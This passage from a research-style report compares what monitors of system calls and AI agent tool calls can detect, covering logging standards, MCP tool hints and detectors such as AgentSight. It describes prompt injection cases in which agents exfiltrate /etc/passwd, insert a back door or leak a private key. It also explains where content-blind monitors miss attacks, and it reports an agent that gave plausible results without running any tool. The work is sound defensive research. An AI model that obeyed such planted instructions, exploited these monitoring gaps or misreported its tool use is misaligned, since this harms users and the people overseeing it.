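One of these monitors discards the arguments and the other discards the order, so the natural next step is to keep both. Maggi and colleagues argue that Mutz and colleagues' first assumption is too strong, because some attacks can be detected only from the order of calls and others only from the order and arguments together.

Their system first groups the uses of each system call by similar arguments. In the Lincoln data, `open` accounts for between 86% and 96% of the calls, so a list of names alone is mostly `open` repeated. But a program may use `open` both to load a shared library and to read a user's file, and grouping makes these separate events, such as `open2` and `open10`.

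The system then learns how often each event follows each other event, which is a Markov chain. For every new call it computes

$$P = P_c \cdot P_m,$$

where $P_c$ is how well the arguments fit the closest group and $P_m$ is the probability of moving to that group from the previous one. It also keeps a running score for the whole trace. If either score falls below the lowest value from training, it flags the program. Simply multiplying the probabilities for the running score didn't work, because the product was close to zero after about 25 calls even in harmless traces. The authors had to rescale it.

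For file paths, the system stores a tree of directories with a probability for each branch. A path in `/payroll` that is the same length as a normal path would still stand out if nothing in training came from that directory. The combination also helps an analyst see what happened after an attack. In an attack on `fdformat`, the system flagged the overlong argument, then an unfamiliar step from one kind of `open` to another, and then a change of file permissions that had never followed such a step in training.

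In a new test, Maggi and colleagues recorded two programs on FreeBSD, another Unix-like system. The monitor caught every attack on both programs when it used the Markov chain. Without the chain, it caught 88% of the attacks on the archiving program `bsdtar` and none on `eject`. The false alarm rate for `bsdtar` was 1.6% of sequences with or without the chain.

The result for `eject` is weaker evidence for keeping the order than it looks. The attack showed up in a very long argument at the start of the run, and the authors attribute the difference to thresholds they calculated using the Markov chain. The results also cover only 15 attacks in total, and one of the counts is probably wrong, because 88% isn't a possible share of the seven they report for `bsdtar`.

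Tandon and Chan (2003), in *Learning rules from system call arguments and sequences for anomaly detection*, approached the problem differently, and Tandon (2008) gives a fuller account in *Machine Learning for Host-based Anomaly Detection*. Their software learns rules from normal traces. One rule is that when the call is `close`, the first argument is one of five values. If $n$ is the number of training cases that the rule covers, $r$ the number of values it allows and $t$ the time since the last unfamiliar value, then breaking the rule adds

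$$\frac{t\,n}{r}$$

to the anomaly score. A rule that allowed five values in 500 cases has $n/r = 100$. Breaking it counts for more than breaking a rule that allowed fifty values, and several violations in quick succession count for less than isolated ones.

Mutz and colleagues had changed both the record and the detection method. Tandon isolated the effect of the record much better by running one learning algorithm on four versions of it. The data again came from Lincoln Laboratory and included 33 attacks of several kinds. For each detector, attacks caught were plotted against false alarms, up to a false alarm rate of 1%. The table shows the area under each curve as a share of the area a perfect detector would achieve. It includes t-stide, a descendant of Forrest's method, for comparison.

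| What the monitor reads | Method | Share of the maximum area |
|---|---|---|
| Names of six calls in a row | t-stide | 46.8% |
| Names of six calls in a row | Learned rules | 39.1% |
| Name and arguments of one call | Learned rules | 60.3% |
| Names of six calls, arguments of one | Learned rules | 60.5% |
| Names and arguments of all six | Learned rules | 54.5% |

With the same algorithm, replacing the order of calls with their arguments raises the figure from 39.1% to 60.3%. The arguments include each call's return value and error status. Adding the order back makes almost no difference. The fullest record does worse than the record of a single call, even though an ideal monitor would do at least as well with the fuller record. Tandon explains that each strange argument appeared in six overlapping windows and so set off six alarms.

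When the monitors could raise no false alarms, however, the sequence methods caught the most attacks. At ten false alarms a day, the rules for arguments caught only 13 of the 33 attacks, and the rules for both arguments and sequences caught only 14. Arguments helped mainly against break-ins from outside and attacks that disrupt a service, while sequence methods did better when a local user tried to gain administrator rights.

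Tandon also looked at what had set off the alarms, and it was often not the attack itself. In one case, an intruder got in through a guest account. The monitor missed the login and raised an alarm only later, when the intruder tried to control a device using an unfamiliar argument to `ioctl`. Unfamiliar `ioctl` arguments also caused many false alarms. An attack counted as detected if any alarm followed within 60 seconds, so some of the detections were largely luck. An operator who received such an alarm would know that something was odd, but not that somebody had broken in.

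System calls take different numbers of arguments, so many fields stay blank in a format shared by all calls. One version of the software could learn that a field should be blank, and another could not. At ten false alarms a day, the first caught 13 attacks and the second caught 11. A designer who drops a field because it is usually empty may therefore remove information that a monitor could have used.

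Maggi and colleagues disagree with Tandon about the value of the order of system calls, though both think the calls' arguments are worth reading. Their data can't settle the disagreement, because the Lincoln Laboratory traces are so regular that order may have had little left to add, and the FreeBSD test covers only two programs.

### A filter that sees addresses but not file names

A monitor can have access to an argument's value but not to what that value refers to. Linux includes a filter called seccomp, which can stop a program's system calls before they run. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the filter receives the number that identifies the call, the raw values of its arguments and a few other facts. It can then allow the call, log it, return an error or kill the program.

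Raw values are enough when an argument is a plain number. For example, a filter could let a web server call `setuid`, which changes the account a program runs under, only with the ID of an account that has limited rights. But a file name is text of varying length, so the program stores it in its own memory and passes the kernel a pointer, the address where the text begins. The filter receives the address but is not allowed to read the text stored there.

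This rule exists because the text is in memory that the program controls, so it could change after the filter checks it, and the kernel could then open a different file from the one the filter approved. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race, and the documentation says it is common in tools that intercept system calls. Seccomp filters check only the raw values, which don't have this problem. The designers gave up information about the file so that the filter could rely on every value it checks.

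*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) lists the system calls that appear in the attack signatures of Falco and Tracee, two security monitors for Linux, and shows that much of the information in these calls is passed through pointers. `openat2` takes pointers to the file name and the options for opening the file, `connect` takes a pointer to the network address, and `execve` takes pointers to the new program's name and arguments. A few calls, including `setuid`, have no pointer arguments.

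A seccomp filter could therefore stop the office agent's email tool from opening any file or making any connection. But it could not let the tool open the sales report while blocking the payroll file, or limit its connections to the company's own mail server. The names of the two files might be at different memory addresses, but those addresses are no more useful than the call ID in Priya's record.

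Even the number that identifies a call can be ambiguous, because some machines support several conventions for making system calls, and the same number may stand for different calls under different conventions. According to the documentation, the biggest pitfall in writing a filter is forgetting to check which convention applies.

Seccomp can also pass a call to a supervising program, which can read the text in memory if it has the necessary rights. The documentation advises the supervisor to copy the arguments into its own memory before deciding. It also warns that when an interrupted call restarts, the supervisor must check it again, because the memory may have changed. The documentation says that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and recommends other security mechanisms for rules about how information flows.

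### Newer data

Repeating these comparisons on modern attacks requires data that include arguments, which many public datasets lack. *A Resource-Aware Behavior Reconstruction and Hierarchical Semantic Learning Framework* (2026) notes that ADFA-LD and many other widely used Linux datasets contain only the names of system calls. Some recent datasets contain even less. *A Crowdsensing Intrusion Detection Dataset For Decentralized Federated Learning Models* (2025) describes a malware dataset that records how many system calls of each type a device made in each ten-second window.

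*A Resource-Aware Behavior Reconstruction and Hierarchical Semantic Learning Framework* comes with a new public dataset that includes system call arguments. The dataset has 329 malicious samples, including malware and attacks on known vulnerabilities, and normal activity from 15 kinds of Linux use, such as managing files. Researchers could use it to repeat Tandon's experiment on attacks that a 500-character limit may not catch.

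## Agent tool calls with and without their content

By default, a widely used standard for logging AI agents records the name of each tool call without its arguments, which is roughly what Forrest's monitor recorded. The arguments and the response returned are the call's content, and other facts, such as the tool's name, the time and the outcome, are its metadata.

### What the standard record contains

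OpenTelemetry's conventions give every field a requirement level. Logging software must fill in a required field and should normally fill in a recommended one, but it leaves an opt-in field empty unless someone turns it on. The table shows the levels for a tool call in version 1.41 of the conventions, with the values for Priya's email.

| Field | Level | Priya's email |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Required | `execute_tool` |
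| Tool name | Required | `send_email` |
| Error type | Required if the call failed | – |
| Call ID | Recommended if available | `call_7f3a` |
| Tool description | Recommended if available | "Send an email" |
| Tool type | Recommended if available | `function` |
| Arguments | Opt-in | – |
| Result | Opt-in | – |

Until recently, OpenTelemetry recommended but did not require recording even the tool's name. It now requires the name because it forms part of the record's title. Greptime's history of the conventions (2026) lists this change under version 1.41.

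The record of a tool call can lack the arguments even when they appear elsewhere. In one of OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples*, a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model's reply contains the full tool call, including the city, but the sample record of the tool's execution contains only the operation, the tool's name and type, and the call ID. A monitor could use the ID to match the two, but the field for the model's replies is also opt-in, so a default log has the city in neither place.

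The result field has another gap because it is meant only for calls that succeed. If a call fails, the record has an error type such as `timeout`, and the conventions ask developers to choose error types from a small set of values.

Besides size and privacy, OpenTelemetry cites storage costs as a reason not to record prompts and model outputs by default. It describes two alternatives. The first is to put the content in the log itself, which it considers suitable for settings such as testing before launch. The second, which it recommends for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, is to store the content separately, with its own access rules, and put only a reference in the log. A monitor that can read the log but not the separate storage still can't read the content, just as under the default.

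The field for arguments is also fairly new. Greptime lists "call details" among the additions in version 1.38, and software written for version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep producing the old format unless the operator changes a setting. The operator may therefore have to opt in twice, to the newer format and to recording the arguments.

In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved these conventions to their own repository. As of 21 August, the repository still marked them as under development and had no official release, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article published by the gateway company TrueFoundry. Recording content remained opt-in, but the details could still change.

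### Argument and response manipulation

The payroll email is an argument manipulation attack, in which the agent calls a tool it often uses but with at least one argument the user did not intend. In a response manipulation attack, the tool's reply is false and the agent acts on it. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) gives a swapped file path as an example of the first, and a safety check whose answer changes from "true" to "false" as an example of the second.

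A record without content shows neither kind, because the agent may call the same tools in the same order, and every call may succeed. If the record includes response lengths, the lengths for "true" and "false" differ by one character, but so do those of many harmless responses. An agent that picks the wrong recipient by mistake produces the same record as one that an attacker has misled.

These attacks resemble the attacks on security-critical data that monitors of system call names miss. They differ from Ray's pairs of identical calls, which can't be told apart by their recorded arguments.

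### Two descriptions of the same sessions

Zavrak measured how much content adds to detection by giving a detector two descriptions of the same agent sessions. The main data come from RAS-Eval, a security test set of 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. The data include 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker altered arguments, responses or both. The detector judges a session only after it has ended, so it can support an investigation but can't block a call.

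The detector represents each session as a graph, with one node for each tool call. It links consecutive calls, and also links two calls when text from the first call's response reappears in the second call's arguments. If the office agent looked up Priya's address and later passed it to `send_email`, the detector would link those two calls even if others came between them.

A graph neural network called GraphSAGE then processes the session. It starts with a list of numbers for each call and combines each list with those of the linked calls. It does this twice, so each call's final list also reflects calls up to two links away. The detector takes the average and maximum of these lists across the session, and a small classifier turns the result into a score.

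The two versions initially describe each call with different numbers. In the metadata version, these represent the tool's name, the length of the response and a hash of the arguments. OpenTelemetry's default record is slightly different, as it includes times and errors but no hash or response length.

The content version uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Zavrak used a general-purpose model to compute 384 numbers from the arguments and another 384 from the response. The model processed only the first 512 characters of each, so the end of a long email would not affect the embedding.

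### What a hash can show

A hash function turns a text of any length into a number. The same text always gives the same number, while even a tiny change normally gives an unrelated one. Zavrak applied a hash function called MD5 to all the arguments of a call together and kept the remainder after dividing by 10,000:

$$v = \text{MD5}(\text{arguments}) \bmod 10{,}000.$$

Suppose this gives 4,812 for Priya's email and 377 for the payroll email. A monitor can detect that the arguments differ, but not whether the difference is a new recipient or a corrected typo in the subject line. The distance between the numbers is also meaningless, so an email with the value 4,813 is no more likely to resemble Priya's than one with the value 377.

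Almost every email has different text, so almost every email, harmful or not, has a new hash, just as every call has a new ID. But the hash repeats when the arguments repeat, so a monitor can recognise a scheduled job that makes exactly the same call every night. If that job's hash changes one night, the change shows only that something about the call is new.

Keeping only the remainder also means that different arguments sometimes share a value. Among 1,000 emails with different arguments, about 50 of the 499,500 pairs would share a value by chance.

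### How much the content added

In the main test, no task appeared in both the training and test data. The detector's AUROC was 0.640 with metadata and 0.917 with content.

| Record | Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | GraphSAGE | 0.640 |
| Content | GraphSAGE | 0.917 |
| Content | GCN, another graph network | 0.902 |
| Content | GAT, another graph network | 0.891 |
| Content | Neural network without links | 0.896 |
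| Content | Logistic regression | 0.917 |
| Content | Random forest | 0.974 |
| Content | XGBoost | 0.975 |

The detectors that read content all scored about 0.89 or higher, and the links between calls made little difference. The best two, random forest and XGBoost, combine the results of many decision trees. Both received only the average and maximum of each session's embeddings, with no information about the order of the calls.

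Zavrak does not report a tree ensemble that reads metadata alone, so the gap between 0.640 and 0.975 reflects both the added content and a better detector. Comparing the two GraphSAGE scores is fairer and gives a gain of 28 points. However, one table lists the 0.640 under GraphSAGE and another lists it under GAT. If it belongs to GAT, the matching score with content is 0.891 and the gain is 25 points.

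The metadata score is also imprecise. Its standard deviation across three random divisions of the tasks was 0.106, compared with 0.018 for GraphSAGE with content. The metadata version also used content indirectly, because finding the links between calls requires comparing the text of responses and arguments. A log without content couldn't supply those links, but they helped only slightly in the other tests, which suggests that they added little to the metadata score.

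A high AUROC doesn't guarantee few false alarms in daily use. Attacks make up 86% of the sessions in these data, whereas an office might see 20 attacks in 1,000 sessions. At the error rates Zavrak reports for XGBoost, the detector would catch 18 or 19 of those 20 attacks and wrongly flag about 70 harmless sessions, so roughly four out of five alarms would be false.

These detectors also learn from labelled attacks, and few companies are likely to have hundreds of recorded attacks on their own agents. In a separate test, GAT had an AUROC of 0.944 when trained on all the labels and 0.800 when trained on a tenth of them, or about 350 sessions. Zavrak tried to reduce the need for labels by first training the network on harmless sessions alone, but with a tenth of the labels this lowered the AUROC to 0.686.

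### Attacks that content-based detectors still miss

Zavrak breaks down the results by type of attack for GraphSAGE with content, on one of the three divisions of the tasks. The detector did much worse when an attacker had changed only the arguments.

| What the attacker changed | Attacked sessions | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and responses | 527 | 86.9% |
| Responses only | 77 | 81.8% |
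| Arguments only | 57 | 36.8% |

The detector caught 21 of the 57 attacks that changed arguments alone. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to a half. Zavrak's explanation is that replacing one value, such as a file path or the ID of a research paper, changes the embedding so little that the difference can fall within normal variation. When an attacker also changes the responses, the detector receives much more altered text.

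The payroll email is the kind of attack that was hardest for the detector to catch. Recording its recipient and attachment makes detection possible, but an embedding of all the arguments may still be very similar to the embedding of any other email with a report attached. The older models of system call arguments had a similar weakness, because they discarded the one word in a path that mattered.

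The overall scores therefore depend heavily on the mix of attacks. About 80% of the attacks in this test changed both arguments and responses. A company whose attackers can influence what the agent reads but can't alter the tools' responses should expect a lower detection rate.

Scores were also lower on ATBench, a collection of about 1,000 agent sessions selected and checked by hand. It covers 2,084 tools and more varied attacks, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. Random forest scored highest of the detectors, at 0.784, and GraphSAGE with content scored 0.762. At its normal threshold, random forest caught 61% of attacks and wrongly flagged 21% of harmless sessions.

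Zavrak attributes the lower scores to subtler attacks and shorter sessions, typically with two or three tool calls. The paper gives no metadata scores for ATBench, so it's unclear how much the content helped there. On a third dataset, which added harmless sessions from another source, XGBoost reached 0.986, but Zavrak warns that the detector may have partly learned to recognise where the sessions came from.

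The main dataset has a similar problem. Its harmless sessions come from eight language models, but every attack targets the same one, glm-4-flash. A detector could score well partly by recognising that model's style. Zavrak checked whether metadata could identify glm-4-flash among the harmless sessions and got an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than guessing. But the embeddings might still identify it, because they contain information about the text. This would inflate the content scores but not the metadata scores, making the content look more useful than it is. Comparing harmless and attacked sessions from glm-4-flash alone would test this, but the dataset has too few harmless ones.

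### Testing on tasks that the detector has already seen

Metadata looks far better when training and test sessions come from the same tasks. Zavrak compared the main test with an ordinary random split, in which sessions from one task can appear in both the training and test sets. These scores are for GAT.

| Record | New tasks in the test | Shared tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 | 0.258 |
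| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 | 0.101 |

Judged by the random split alone, metadata seems nearly good enough. Zavrak argues that each task uses its own set of tools, so the detector learns to recognise particular tasks instead of signs of an attack. Recognising the task can raise the score if attacks are more common in some tasks than in others. The hash probably adds to the effect, because repeated runs of one task often make identical calls, so a hash from training can reappear in the test. In a new task, most hashes will be new.

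The random split may be the more realistic test for some agents. An agent that runs the same twenty jobs every night repeats tasks that its monitor has seen, so metadata may be more useful than one would expect from the 0.640 result. However, the operator would also need examples of attacks on those jobs. The test with new tasks is closer to real use for an office agent that gets new requests every day.

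### Valid calls with wrong values

A tool's input schema sets the form of each argument. For `send_email`, it might require an email address for the recipient and text for the file path. The agent's software can reject a call that breaks these rules, but a call that emails the payroll file to a stranger passes because both arguments have the required form. The tool then sends the email and reports success.

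In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested what happens when a tool call is valid but wrong. The agents used simulated tools for calendars, weather, medical records and shopping. In some runs, the test software intercepted the first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong value that still fitted the schema, such as Manchester instead of London, another patient's ID or a date moved by 180 days. The agent then received the tool's response to the altered call and carried on.

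One monitor in the study included an error check that stopped a run when a second call failed, either because it broke the input schema or because the tool returned an error. The check stopped 3.2% of 374 runs with an altered argument and 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without one, so it did not help detect the changes. A call with an altered argument can still be valid. For example, a request for the wrong patient's record runs normally and returns a real record.

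The altered arguments still caused many wrong outcomes. Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair used the same task and model, but only one had an altered argument. The outcome was wrong in 52.4% of the unaltered runs and 74.5% of the altered ones. In 516 pairs, the agent completed the task correctly without the alteration, but in 286 of those it got the task wrong with the alteration. In 157 of these 286 cases, the agent never repeated the call with the right value.

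The size of this effect may differ in other agents. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the prompts didn't include the tools' input schemas, which made malformed calls more common and raised the error rate even in unaltered runs. Newer agents may notice more often that a weather report is for the wrong city. But a check based only on whether calls failed would still miss a wrong call that ran successfully.

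The experiment also shows why it matters whether a log records the arguments the agent requested or the ones that were executed. In 152 of those 157 cases, the agent had written the correct values and the test software had changed them afterwards. A log of only the requested values would show nothing wrong. Gurram's logs kept both, so the change was visible. An operator who turns on OpenTelemetry's arguments field would need to know which of the two it contains.

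Content helps only if the monitor has something to compare it with. Gurram also had three language models judge the agents' final answers, and the altered arguments raised the error rate by only 2.5 points by their majority verdict, instead of 22. The judges' reference texts described the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", but didn't give the correct temperature. Gurram's own measure compared the executed arguments with the user's request, and the final answer with what the tool should have returned. This was possible because the simulated tools always give the same response to the same call, which most live tools don't.

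Earlier versions of Gurram's paper reported that the monitor reduced hallucination in every model that called tools. The revised paper withdraws that claim, because most of the apparent benefit came from how often the monitor declined to answer. With GPT-4o-mini, wrong answers fell from 55.8% to 32.8% of tasks, but declining the same number of tasks at random would have brought them down to 37.1%. When Gurram scored the same runs with the stricter measure, the monitor did worse than random. It declined 186 tasks, 100 of which the agent had got wrong without the monitor, whereas 186 tasks chosen at random would have included about 130 wrong answers.

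An error check can also make an agent that runs no tools look reliable, because there are no failed calls to count. In 165 of its 175 runs with the altered-argument test switched on, Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool, and it often reported a plausible result anyway. This happened mainly because the software around the models let a model request a tool and give its final answer in the same message, then ended the run before the tool could start. In an earlier version of the analysis, Gemini 2.0 Flash had appeared to reject 95% of the altered arguments.

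Gurram suggests comparing the executed arguments with the user's request, for example by checking that the city in the call is the one the user named. In a replay of the logs, this check separated altered runs from unaltered ones. Gurram presents the check only as a direction for research, because the experiment partly built in the difference it looks for. The check also needs the user's request, which isn't part of the tool call.

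## Effects that the record of a tool call leaves out

Even a log of the executed arguments records only what a tool received. The tool may then make changes that the log omits, such as deleting a file or sending a second message. One class of attack hides harmful effects like these behind an ordinary call. Every recorded value in such an attack can be exactly what the user wanted, whereas a full record of argument manipulation would contain the wrong value.

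### How a call can do more than its record shows

Suppose the office agent runs a script called `make_report.sh`. The record contains the script's name and perhaps its options, but the script can start other programs, which can open files and connect to other machines. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) lists untrusted code that agents run on developers' machines, including shell commands that a language model wrote, scripts that the agent fetched during the task and plugins of unknown origin. Logging a script's full text helps, but the text may name the programs it starts without including their code.

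A tool's code can also do more than its description suggests. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, give the example of a `write_file` tool whose description mentions only writing text to a file. The tool writes the file but also sends its name and the size of the text to a metrics service. The agent's log would contain the path, the text and a successful result, but not the extra message. Adam and colleagues point out that even this message may leak private data if the text is part of a company's closed source code. An email tool that secretly copied its developer on every message would do far more damage, and the recorded arguments of Priya's email would still all be correct.

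Effects are even harder to observe when the tool runs on somebody else's computer. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes a server that gives each new shopping basket an ID, such as `bsk_a1b2c3`. The agent passes that ID in later calls, while the server keeps the contents. If the server also had a tool for paying, the record of a payment might contain only the ID, much as a seccomp filter receives a memory address instead of a file name. A monitor with a log of every earlier call could list the items the agent had added, but it couldn't check what the server charged for.

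Under the current version of the protocol, the tool's reply has no standard field for what the call changed. It contains a marker that the call is complete, the returned content and, where relevant, an error flag. A developer can design a structured result that lists the changes, but the protocol doesn't require one, and the list would come from the same server whose effects are in question. The protocol also recommends that client software (the agent's side of the connection) show users a tool's inputs before a call, to help prevent leaks. But somebody who checked Priya's email this way would see her address and the right attachment, and would have no reason to object.

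### Four hints about a tool's effects

MCP does include a small schema for effects. Since March 2025, server developers have been able to attach four true-or-false hints, called annotations, to each tool. The table gives their meanings and defaults from Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, a reference for the current data formats. It also shows plausible values for the office agent's email tool.

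| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | `send_email` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, not just additions | True | False |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open-ended set of outside parties | True | True |

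Sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing, but sending it twice delivers two copies, and the recipient could be anyone. The second and third hints apply only if the tool is not read-only, so the four hints allow only ten different descriptions. Even "read-only" can be interpreted differently. CloudTrail marks sending an email as read-only, presumably because it changes nothing in the sender's account.

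Client software uses the hints mainly to decide whether to ask the user for confirmation. It might run a read-only tool without asking and show a warning before a destructive one. `openWorldHint` also matters after the call, because results from outside sources may contain planted instructions.

### Why clients should not trust the hints

Developers write the hints for their own tools. They can deliberately mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, or they can forget an effect or update the code without updating the hints. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

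In a March 2026 blog post, the maintainers of Model Context Protocol recall that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, reviewed the original proposal and asked what the hints were for. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether. The final specification was a compromise in which every annotation is only a hint and each client decides how much weight to give it.

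By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations changes things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with the outside world. Any hint that differs from these defaults makes the tool look safer, so believing an unknown server's hints can only make a client less careful. A company that runs its own servers can reasonably rely more on their hints, since it can check the code.

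According to the maintainers, most clients trust any server that a user has installed. Many servers have no annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. According to *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026), only one of the 18 tools in the project's own example server had annotations until that change added the rest in May 2026. As of March, no MCP client let users filter tools by their hints. The closest thing in use was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on.

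### One label for every call

A hint belongs to a tool, so it is the same for every call. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), a proposal to change the specification, gives the example of a `manage_files` tool that can both read and delete files. Its developer has to mark it as destructive, so clients ask for confirmation even when a call only reads a file. Users who see too many of these requests may start approving them without looking.

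For the same reason, the hints add little to a log. If a record already identifies the tool and its server, a monitor can look up the hints, so adding them to each record doesn't help it tell one call from another. They're more useful for a tool the monitor hasn't seen before, because they at least group it with similar tools.

SamMorrowDrums proposes letting a client send the intended arguments to the server before the call and receive hints for that call alone. The server would label a request to read a file as read-only and not destructive. This would prevent many unnecessary confirmations, but the hints would still come from the server, and they would predict the call's effects rather than record them. They also wouldn't distinguish Priya's email from the payroll email, since each adds one message and goes to someone outside the tool's own system.

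Tool calls that are harmless on their own can cause harm in combination. In an example from Adam and colleagues, a user asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and later asks it to publish the project on GitHub. If the file contains a private key for an online service, publishing the project leaks the key. Adam and colleagues saw Claude 4.5 Haiku do this. Correct hints on both tools wouldn't have prevented the leak, because the danger depended on what was in the file and where it went next.

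The maintainers call such combinations the "lethal trifecta", a term from the writer Simon Willison. An agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send information out. Users often combine tools from several servers, so a session can have all three abilities even if no single tool does. A client could use `openWorldHint` to spot some of the risk, but that hint doesn't distinguish receiving outside material from sending data out, and none of the four hints marks private data.

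### Whether to add more hints

The maintainers deliberately keep the list short. For any new hint, they suggest asking what a client would do differently because of it, and each of the four existing hints has an answer. For example, a client can safely retry a failed call if the tool is idempotent. If a label is useful only when it is true, such as a promise that a tool never sends data out, they treat it as a guarantee that network controls or a sandbox (a restricted environment for running code) should enforce. A company that controls both the client and the server can already add its own fields to a tool's metadata, but other people's clients will ignore them.

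Demand for more hints comes mainly from large companies. Developers of autonomous agents tend to find confirmation requests a nuisance and rely on sandboxes instead.

The March post lists five open proposals. The most ambitious, SEP-1913, comes from staff at GitHub and OpenAI who ran into gaps while using MCP in their own products. It would label the results of calls as well as the tools, marking data as private or sensitive, for example, and keep those labels attached as the data moves through a session. This is probably the most useful proposal for a monitor, because a result's label can differ from one call to the next. The experimental code for it that kapil8811 submitted to the project in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK* also includes labels for where data goes and how severe an outcome could be. WebMCP, a related system for browsers, already has a hint that a tool's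 output may contain untrusted content, according to Puppeteer's *WebMCPAnnotation interface*.

None of these proposals has changed MCP's hints so far. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April 2026, set up a group to consider them. It lists four proposals, including SEP-1862 and SEP-1913, all still drafts. The group can make recommendations but can't change the specification. The latest revision of the specification came out in July 2026, and its list of changes, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), doesn't mention tool annotations.

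### Kernel events show effects without their purpose

A monitor in the operating system's kernel can record many of a tool's effects, so an operator doesn't have to rely on the developer's account of what the tool does. But the monitor's record leaves out the reason for those effects.

System call names are also general. A program uses the same `write` call to save a file, send data over a network and pass data to another program. Even when the monitor identifies which of these happened, the event may be part of many different tasks. For example, many harmless programs on Linux read `/etc/passwd`, which lists the machine's user accounts, to turn user IDs into names. A monitor that raised an alarm at every read would produce too many false alarms to be useful.

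Zheng and colleagues describe an agent asked to tidy up some code. While looking for documentation, it reads a web page with planted instructions and adds a back door to the code instead. The agent's log shows that a script ran successfully, and the kernel's record shows a process writing to a file. Both records would look much the same if the agent had done its job.

### How AgentSight links requests to effects

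AgentSight, a monitoring system, uses three kinds of evidence to link the model's replies to kernel events. First, it builds a family tree of processes by recording each one's parent, so it can trace a process back to the agent even if several other programs come in between. Second, it links a reply to events in a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. Third, it searches the arguments of system calls for text from the reply, such as a file name, a web address or a command.

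The process tree, timing and matching text can each help link an event to an agent, but none is enough on its own. The process tree shows that the event came from the agent, but not which step caused it. Timing can help identify the step, unless the agent is doing several things at once or a slow program acts after the time window being checked. Text that appears in both the event and the model's reply is strong evidence, but a downloaded script may open a file whose name never appeared in the reply.

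In a test of prompt injection, AgentSight recorded 521 events while a coding agent built a small project. The project's instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent the contents of `/etc/passwd` to an outside server. AgentSight merged the events into 37 and passed them to a second language model, which was instructed to act as a security analyst. The second model rated the session as very likely an attack because the agent's actions didn't fit its task. It could make that comparison only because its input included both the task and the effects.

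This one example shows that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how often AgentSight would flag an ordinary build, or how many attacks it would catch out of a larger set. Their other two case studies concern wasted effort. In one, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same wrong arguments, and in the other, six coding agents got in each other's way by locking files. The second model also reads text that an attacker may have written, and the researchers did not test whether such text could mislead it.

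AgentSight appears to slow an agent only slightly. Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code, a coding agent, on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without it.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting to know a project | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a project | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

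The average increase is 2.9%. The individual figures are rough because there were so few runs, no variation between them was reported, and a language model's response time can easily vary by a second or more. The figures also measure only how long the agent took, not the cost of the second model's analysis.

AgentSight, like any monitor of local system calls, would miss an email tool secretly sending copies of emails to its developer if the tool ran on an outside company's computers.

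### Checking a tool's code before it runs

Adam and colleagues start from the tool's code instead. They use static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it and considers everything the code could do. This produces a short summary of the tool's possible effects, called a synopsis. For the `write_file` tool with hidden metrics, the synopsis shows that the text can affect both the file system and the network. Like MCP's hints, the synopsis is a schema for effects, but a program fills it in from the code, so it would show the metrics' effect on the network even if the developer forgot to mention them.

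The client compares the synopsis with a policy before each call. If the user is working on proprietary code, for example, the policy might forbid all network traffic, and the client would reject the tool.

Analysis alone would enforce other rules too strictly. Suppose the policy lets a tool write only in the current project's folder. The path is an argument, so the analysis can't tell in advance where a call will write, and the client would have to reject the tool even when the path is allowed. Adam and colleagues therefore ask developers to wrap each file or network operation in a small sandbox that checks the operation just before it happens. The client sends the sandboxes' rules with every call. A second analysis confirms that the developer has wrapped every such operation and that the tool's code can't alter the rules.

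The method also handles scripts that start other programs. The prototype runs these programs with a temporary version of the file system and checks their changes against the policy when they finish. Their network traffic goes through a local relay that allows only approved domains.

Adam and colleagues tried the prototype on three scenarios, each with one run that had only the effects the user intended and one that had an unwanted effect. In the first, an agent saves a key in a configuration file, in either the right folder or the wrong one. In the second, a developer works on both open-source and proprietary code, and the problem is a tool with hidden metrics. In the third, the user wants to publish a project on GitHub, with or without a private key in it.

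| Protection | Intended runs allowed | Unwanted effects blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around the whole tool server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with sandboxes for each call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The single sandbox applied the same rules in every situation. It blocked a settings file change that the user had asked for, and let the private key through because its rules allowed network access. Code analysis alone blocked every unwanted effect, but it also blocked a legitimate file because it couldn't confirm the file's path.

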